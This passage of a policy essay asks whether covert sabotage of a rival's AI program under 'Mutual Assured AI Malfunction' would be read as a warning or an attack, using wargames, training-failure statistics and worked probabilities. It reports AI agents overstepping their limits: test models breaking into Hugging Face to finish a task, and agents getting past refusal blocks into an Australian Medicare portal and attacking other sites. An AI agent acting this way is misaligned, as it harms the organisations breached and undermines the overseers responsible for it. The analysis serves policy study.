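The Times also reported that officials had not briefed Trump in detail, partly because they worried about his reaction. A Russian analyst who read this could doubt that the code reflected the president's resolve, much as the Americans in Geneva doubted that Xi knew about Volt Typhoon. A newspaper report also informs the public in both countries, whereas Wang's hint initially reached only a few officials. The Times report removed any doubt about which country was responsible, but it also made the threat public, so the target could not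 quietly give way.

### What AI agents change

AI agents, which can pursue a goal through many steps with some independence, are changing the resources these operations require. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) gives three reasons why cyberattacks have rarely had large strategic effects: attackers could not confidently predict the results, complex secrecy rules hindered them, and they had too few experts to run sophisticated attacks at scale. Sulmeyer argues that AI will mainly relieve the shortage of experts.

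If this is right, attacks will grow in scale faster than they become predictable. That helps a government that wants to cause disruption more than one that wants to send a precise warning. A government that can attack 50 ports at once may still not know whether the ports will close for an hour or a week, and the target will judge its intentions partly by the result.

Access that is easier to gain is also weaker evidence of resolve, because governments that care much less can gain it too. But a government that can replace lost access quickly has less reason to hide it. By Green and Long's reasoning, it should become more willing to reveal what it can do, even though its rival learns less about its resolve from each revelation.

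CSIS's *Red Kraken* wargame, held in July 2026, gives some idea of how such an attack might look to its target. Members of Congress played Washington in a Taiwan crisis set in 2027. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. Each side divided its resources among ten possible targets, including ports, railways and the software that schedules cargo.

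The agent first disrupted West Coast ports for three to five days. When the Americans strengthened their defences at major transport hubs, it kept attacking ports but also targeted logistics software and the companies that connect shippers with their customers. It then corrupted the data that planners used to route cargo. The organisers warn that even a short disruption could occupy American leaders while they worked out whether Beijing was "signaling, preparing for war, or beginning an attack".

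CSIS calls this a theory of coercion, but most of the gains in the game came from delaying American forces, which is closer to brute force. One exercise with an artificial scoring system cannot show what Beijing would do, but it does show that a limited warning would be hard to send through an agent that moves to a new target whenever the defences change, because its attacks would have no recognisable limit like the one Moscow kept to in Korea.

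The rival may also wonder whether anyone ordered the attack. That same month, CSIS notes, OpenAI revealed that models being tested on their hacking skills had got onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, to complete the task. If a military's AI agent attacked a foreign power station in the same way, without orders, investigators might correctly trace the attack to that military and still be wrong to infer anything about its leaders' resolve.

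## Would sabotage of an AI program be read as a warning or as an attack?

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI) proposed a way to stop great powers from racing to build superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain. They expect that a government would sabotage a rival's project if it saw that the rival was about to build superintelligence alone. If every government knows this, they argue, the threat of sabotage may deter governments from trying. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

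Supporters of deterring AI projects with the threat of sabotage most want to prevent an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their own successors without human researchers, because a lead of a few months might then become permanent dominance. They also advise governments to clarify the escalation ladder by telling rivals which projects would provoke sabotage and what harsher measures might follow. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an article by supporters of the idea, urges the United States to make clear that destabilising AI projects will provoke retaliation.

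Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that if all other communication fails, "early escalations themselves act as a message that a line has been crossed". This extends Carson and Yarhi-Milo's argument from arms shipments to the sabotage of data centres, since it assumes that the target's leaders will notice the sabotage, know who did it, understand its purpose and believe that more will follow.

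As of early December 2026, there was no confirmed case of one state secretly sabotaging another's AI program. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain that March, but did so in an open war. Any answer about secret sabotage therefore rests on analogy with older operations and on what AI developers already know about failures and intrusions.

### Would anyone notice?

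AI training runs often fail without sabotage. Meta reported in 2024 that training the largest of its Llama 3 models on about 16,000 graphics chips was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or roughly once every three hours. It attributed about 78 percent of these interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. In six cases, chips had produced wrong results without signaling an error. Newer runs use different equipment, so their rates may differ.

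At Meta's rate, a developer would see about 54 interruptions a week. A saboteur who caused one more each day would raise that to 61. If the faults are independent, the weekly total would commonly vary by about seven anyway, so the developer would have little reason to suspect sabotage.

Sabotage that made a model worse could be even harder to spot, because nobody knows exactly how good an experimental model should have been. The developer might blame its own researchers, as Iran blamed its engineers for the damage from Stuxnet. A fire or a long blackout would get attention, but those can have ordinary causes too.

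Leaders who already expect sabotage are more likely to notice it. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes, a national security official under President Obama, recommends that Washington hold an exercise to test when and how it might stop China from developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks. Chinese officials can read this recommendation, and one who had might check more closely for sabotage after the next serious failure in a Chinese data centre.

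But suspicious leaders also raise more false alarms. At Meta's rate, one large cluster would have about 2,800 unexpected interruptions a year. If investigators wrongly blamed sabotage for one in every thousand, they would mistake about three interruptions a year for foreign messages. This mistake becomes more likely as governments take the idea of mutual sabotage more seriously.

### Who did it, and who finds out?

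The Hugging Face break-in showed that investigators can no longer assume that somebody sent an intruder. It was not the first such incident.

In June 2026, OpenAI's agents got into an online portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the company learned of the suspected breach in mid-August and told Medicare on 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said his government heard almost three months after the event, and complained that OpenAI had notified it by emailing a generic inbox. The agents did not reach anyone's medical records. OpenAI said it had waited so that it could investigate and give a full account, but accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner.

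The agents may not have hacked the portal. Albanese said an agent had got around blocks that repeatedly refused its requests. But Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, checked archived copies of the site and found that its own code sent users of the statistics service to a guest entrance that required no password. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the reporter it was "still unclear" whether this was a hack in the normal sense. Neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's logs.

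Other evidence makes the agents' behavior look less innocent. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, found that in May and June, agents it linked to OpenAI had used real attack techniques against other sites while doing routine data collection. One site belonged to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. OpenAI had judged that an incident involving the same institute "seemed consistent with public access". Pearlman (2026) reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that OpenAI had introduced new measures to prevent a repeat.

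Nobody in this case was trying to send a message, and the company responsible eventually came forward. A government investigating a damaged AI project would probably get no such help. It might trace the intrusion to a laboratory in a rival country and still not know whether that country's leaders had ordered it, the laboratory had acted alone, or an agent had strayed from its task. If investigators were 90 percent sure that the intrusion came from the laboratory, and thought there was a 70 percent chance that an intrusion from there was on government orders, they would be only 63 percent sure that the rival government had ordered the laboratory to do it.

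Slow attribution, already a weakness of cyber threats, matters more when there is little time to bargain. Hendrycks and Khoja expect an intelligence recursion to take months to years to produce superintelligence, so a three-month investigation could use up much of the time available.

The victim may also be a company, which might keep quiet because investors and customers could leave if it admitted that a foreign government had been inside its systems. Smalley and Greig report that Anthropic disclosed in July that its agents had compromised at least three organisations, but did not name them. Even when a company speaks up, officials may be slow to act. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts about the breach show delays and worries in Canberra. A president or general secretary might therefore learn of a warning late or never. Beijing might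 hear sooner than Washington, since leading Chinese AI firms have close ties to the government and must assist it when asked, as Arnold (2025) notes in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*.

The opposite problem is that the sabotage may become public. Within two days of Albanese's announcement, outsiders had used copies of the site in a public archive to work out how the agent might have got into the portal. Transluce also used public records. A sabotage operation that left similar traces would not remain a private signal for long.

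Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists the difficulty of attributing attacks among the reasons MAIM would be less stable than nuclear deterrence. They point out that advanced AI could imitate another country's methods, and ask whom a victim should punish when "an autonomous swarm with no clear operator" attacks it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because a developer who expects sabotage has less reason to begin a risky project, whoever the saboteur might be. They are right, but this does not show that early sabotage works as a message. A government with two hostile rivals needs to know which one it has alarmed before it can ask for terms, judge how far that rival would go or get a promise that the attacks will stop.

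### Three ways to understand the same damage

If the target's leaders establish that a rival government deliberately halted one of their training runs, they could take it as a warning that the rival will do worse unless they change course. They could also take it as an attempt to disable the program by a rival that wants the delay itself and has nothing to discuss. Or they could take it as the start of a wider attack.

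| What the target sees | Favours a conditional warning | Favours an attempt to disable | Favours a wider attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | Small, and it stops | As much as the attacker could manage | Reaches power, communications or military networks |
| Concealment | Easy to find | Looks like an accident | Hidden until a crisis |
| Timing | Soon after a refused demand | When delay hurts the project most | While forces are moving |
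| Communication | A private demand | Silence | Silence or deception |
| Targets left alone | Others just as exposed | Only those out of reach | Few, as the attack spreads |

AI sabotage would often have features from more than one column. The proposal's supporters want governments to tie sabotage to an intelligence recursion, so a warning would naturally come when a recursion begins. An attacker would also gain most from disabling the program then, so the target could infer less from the timing than in the earlier example of the exploding arms depot.

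A data centre used to train AI may also serve banks, hospitals and the armed forces. Delaney warns in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power that an attack on it may look more escalatory than the attacker intended. If military planning software went down along with a training run, the victim's generals would have to consider that the software was the real target.

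An intruder discovered before it did any damage would be even harder to interpret. MAIM requires each side to spy on the other's progress, and Arnold points out that little separates monitoring a rival's research from stealing it. Access that allows either may also let a government prepare sabotage, so the target would have to guess whether the intruder had come to monitor research, steal it or prepare to sabotage it.

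### Would the target know which line it had crossed?

A conditional warning works only if the target knows what would trigger a response. Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI development has no event that both sides would recognise at once, as they would a missile launch. A developer gradually buys more chips, runs larger experiments and lets AI do more of the research. If an attack comes after many small steps, the target may not be able to tell which one provoked it.

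Arnold describes a worse possibility, in which American intelligence might see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it was rushing to build superintelligence and activate plans for sabotage, when China was really preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Chinese leaders could not comply with a demand to stop a superintelligence project they did not have. They would probably conclude that Washington was trying to disable Chinese computing in general, rather than sending a warning.

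This kind of mistake is plausible because outsiders judge AI progress poorly. Arnold cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that cost much less to develop than leading American ones. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. A government that counts chips to judge progress could miss an advance in algorithms, or see a threat in a warehouse of chips used for ordinary business.

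The target may also reject the premise of the warning, that AGI would bring geopolitical dominance. CNAS argues that it would not do so automatically, and finds that AGI is rising among Beijing's AI priorities but is not currently the guiding goal it is in Silicon Valley. Chinese leaders who reject the premise would not see their research as a bid for world power. They might take American sabotage as another attempt to hold back the Chinese economy, alongside export controls on chips.

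Hendrycks and Khoja think critics ask for too much precision. No state has announced exactly how bad a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be to bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down the grid to test that limit. Governments can begin with vague limits and refine them through talks. Delaney makes a similar point about Russia, which does not know exactly when a NATO country would shoot down an intruding aircraft but would probably intrude more often if it knew that none ever would.

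Vague limits work in those cases because a pilot or a hacker has to go out of their way to approach them, whereas an AI developer approaches the limit by doing its ordinary work well. AI systems building the next generation with no humans involved would be a fairly clear violation, and Hendrycks and Khoja's argument is strongest there. But a developer might move from AI doing half of the research to AI doing nearly all of it over a year or two, and sabotage partway through would not show where the limit lay.

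### Would the target retaliate?

Leaders can also have good reason to prepare for a wider attack they think is unlikely. Suppose they put the chance that the sabotage is a conditional warning at 60 percent, an attempt to disable the program at 30 percent and the start of a wider attack at 10 percent. Suppose too that putting their forces on alert means a loss of 5, while being unprepared for a wider attack would mean a loss of 100. The expected loss from not preparing is 10, which is more than the loss from going on alert, so they should go on alert even though they think the sabotage was probably a warning. A saboteur that meant to start a negotiation would then see its rival's forces mobilising.

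Stokes is less worried about cyber operations. He writes in the CNAS report that cyberattacks to sabotage AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*). Much of the experience described above supports him. Neither Stuxnet nor the American cyberattack on Iran in 2019 started a war. Delaney also notes that rivals now treat cyberattacks as normal, whereas missile strikes on civilian data centres would be far outside the accepted rules.

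Wildeford and Delaney write that the United States declared in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China would have to consider that before sabotaging an American AI project. American leaders might not carry out such a threat over a lost training run, but Chinese planners could not be sure of that.

Past restraint offers only limited reassurance, because most earlier cyber operations damaged things that the victims could replace. The case for sabotaging a superintelligence project is that whoever finishes it may dominate the world. If the target agrees, it has lost something far more valuable than a tanker database and has more reason to retaliate. Otherwise, it has less reason to retaliate but will find the attack harder to understand. Stokes's prediction is therefore most plausible when sabotage delays the target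 by a few weeks and least plausible when it determines who finishes first.

### Would the target believe that worse was coming?

Sabotage that delays a rival is useful in itself, so even a government that would never risk war over AI might set a competitor back by two months if it thought it could get away with it. The rival would therefore learn little about what the saboteur would do next, as in the earlier example of the useful operation, where the rival's estimate of resolve rose only from 30 to 36 percent.

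As with the arms depots, a threat to repeat the sabotage would be fairly believable, at least until the target found and closed the route used. The sabotage would add much less credibility to a threat to bomb the data centre.

Delaney argues that a government could show it was serious by escalating gradually, beginning with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage. This would also leave time for negotiation. Delaney is responding to the worry that Washington would dismiss Chinese threats because China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little. But the steps in such an escalation are uneven. Following one cyberattack with a larger one is a small and familiar step, while moving from cyberattacks to missiles risks war between nuclear powers. A target that had watched its rival take three small steps could still doubt that it would launch missiles.

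The stakes, rather than the sabotage, may be the target's best reason to believe the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that powerful states would see a rival's sole control of superintelligence as an imminent threat to their existence, and governments will risk a great deal to survive. If both sides see the stakes this way, the target already has reason to expect extreme measures. Delaney is unsure that both would, and gives only a 70 percent chance that China would expect a near-total loss of power if the United States alone built superintelligence.

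Delaney then gives a 60 percent chance that China, expecting this, would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or stronger attacks, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying the three estimates gives about 25 percent. These are one analyst's judgements about whether the whole arrangement would work, not whether a particular warning would get through. A clear warning would mostly affect the chance that the United States would back down.

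Even a target that fully believed the threat might not give in. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, that halting AI development would mean "loss of the program", the same loss that sabotage would cause. Suppose the program is worth 10 to its owner. The owner would lose 10 for certain by obeying a demand to close it, but would lose 10 by refusing only if the sabotage worked, so the owner should refuse however good the saboteur is.

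Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a rival could object only to the riskiest research, above all a recursion. If the owner would lose 3 by giving up the recursion and would still lose 10 from successful sabotage, it should give in once it thinks the chance of successful sabotage is above 30 percent. This is a good answer, but a narrower demand is harder to convey through sabotage, because a halted data centre looks the same whether the rival objects to everything inside it or to one research method.

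They also suggest that if a government responded to early sabotage by hardening its data centres and refusing to negotiate, others would have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. Refusing all talks would be some evidence of such intentions, but hardening would be very weak evidence, because a peaceful government would also protect its data centres better after an attack. A saboteur that treated ordinary precautions as defiance could convince itself that a second attack was justified.

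### What would make the warning readable?

A private message naming the activity that had to stop would do the most to help a rival read sabotage as a warning. Neither the October 1969 nuclear alert nor the OPLAN 34A raids on North Vietnam came with such a message.

A message would also be evidence that the saboteur wants to bargain. A government that only wanted to delay its rival would usually prefer to keep quiet, so that the rival kept blaming its hardware. Suppose the target's leaders initially think the two aims are equally likely. If 80 percent of governments that want to bargain would send a message, but only 10 percent of those that only want delay would, a message should raise the leaders' estimate that the saboteur wants to bargain from 50 to 89 percent, and silence should lower it to 18 percent. The leaders should still be careful if they receive a message, because the saboteur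 could open talks to keep them occupied while it continued the sabotage.

Limited or reversible damage would support a message that the sabotage was a warning, and would leave the target with less to avenge and more to protect. But the milder the sabotage, the more it looks like an ordinary fault, so without a message it may go unnoticed. Delaney suggests that a policymaker who preferred MAIM to a race could build data centres far from critical civilian and military infrastructure, which would make a limited attack easier to recognise as limited.

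The assurance may be the hardest part to make believable, partly because the target can't easily confirm that an intruder has left. Delaney notes that China might hide malicious code in American training runs, or merely claim to have done so, and that either could stop the United States from trusting its own models. A promise to stop would be worth much less to a target that could never be confident its models were clean.

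The target would also want to know that its rival was not about to take the lead. If an American president halted a recursion while China continued its own, China could pull ahead. Delaney expects that China would probably provoke American escalation if it sabotaged the American program while still racing, but that a China worried enough to use sabotage would probably accept limits on itself in return. Somebody would have to check those limits, and Hendrycks and Khoja mention ways to verify the location of chips and AI-assisted inspections of data centres, though they describe work on such measures as promising and early.

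For any of this to happen quickly, the two governments need a working channel before a crisis. In May 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing and, according to CNAS, told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. In August CNAS was still recommending that Washington create diplomatic channels with China on AI and put AGI on the agenda. The presidents were due to hold talks on AI governance in Washington in September, and Stokes said beforehand that the best case was that both sides would find them constructive. Even that would fall well short of a line that officials could use in the first hours after a data centre failed. At the Geneva meeting on Volt Typhoon, half a day of talks was enough to link the intrusions to Taiwan, but the Americans had already spent many months investigating them.

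### What would a message do to the odds?

A government that admits to sabotage risks losing the access it used, a risk that comes with any cyber threat. If it only says "that was us", the target may suspect it of taking credit for a hardware fault. To prove the claim, it has to reveal something only the saboteur would know, such as when the trouble actually began, which gives investigators a place to start looking.

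An example with invented numbers shows what it might get in return. Suppose a government secretly halts a rival's training run as a warning that more runs will fail unless the rival ends a recursion. There is a 60 percent chance that the rival's leaders learn it was sabotage, a 70 percent chance that they then identify the government behind it, a 40 percent chance that they then see a conditional warning, and a 60 percent chance that they then believe it. The chance that the warning gets all the way through is about 10 percent:

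0.6 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.6 ≈ 10 percent

Now suppose the government also sends a private message. The first two chances rise to 95 percent and the third to 80 percent. The chance of belief stays at 60 percent, because words alone do little to show resolve:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.6 ≈ 43 percent

| What the rival's leaders conclude | Without a message | With a message |
|---|---|---|
| It was an ordinary failure | 40% | 5% |
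| It was sabotage, but they don't identify the government behind it | 18% | 5% |
| That government was attacking them, not warning them | 25% | 18% |
| It was a warning, but a bluff | 7% | 29% |
| It was a warning, and more will follow | 10% | 43% |

Without a message, the sabotage is two and a half times as likely to look like an attack as to succeed as a warning. With a message, it is more likely to succeed as a warning than to look like an attack, but the chance that it looks like an attack falls only from 25 to 18 percent. Leaders who would otherwise have blamed a faulty chip now know who was responsible, and some of them will not believe that the sabotage was only a warning. Disbelief becomes the most common reason the warning fails, and a clearer message would not fix that.

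The calculation assumes that exposing the access does not weaken the threat. If the rival closes the route and the chance that it believes the threat falls from 60 to 30 percent, the warning gets through about 22 percent of the time, which is half the earlier rate but still twice the rate with silence.

A government that mainly wanted delay would care more about the first row of the table. Silent sabotage passes for an ordinary failure 40 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for sabotage with a message, so this government would have good reason not to send one. Rival leaders can work this out too. If they discovered sabotage and received no explanation, they could reasonably assume that they were under attack, even when the saboteur meant to warn them.
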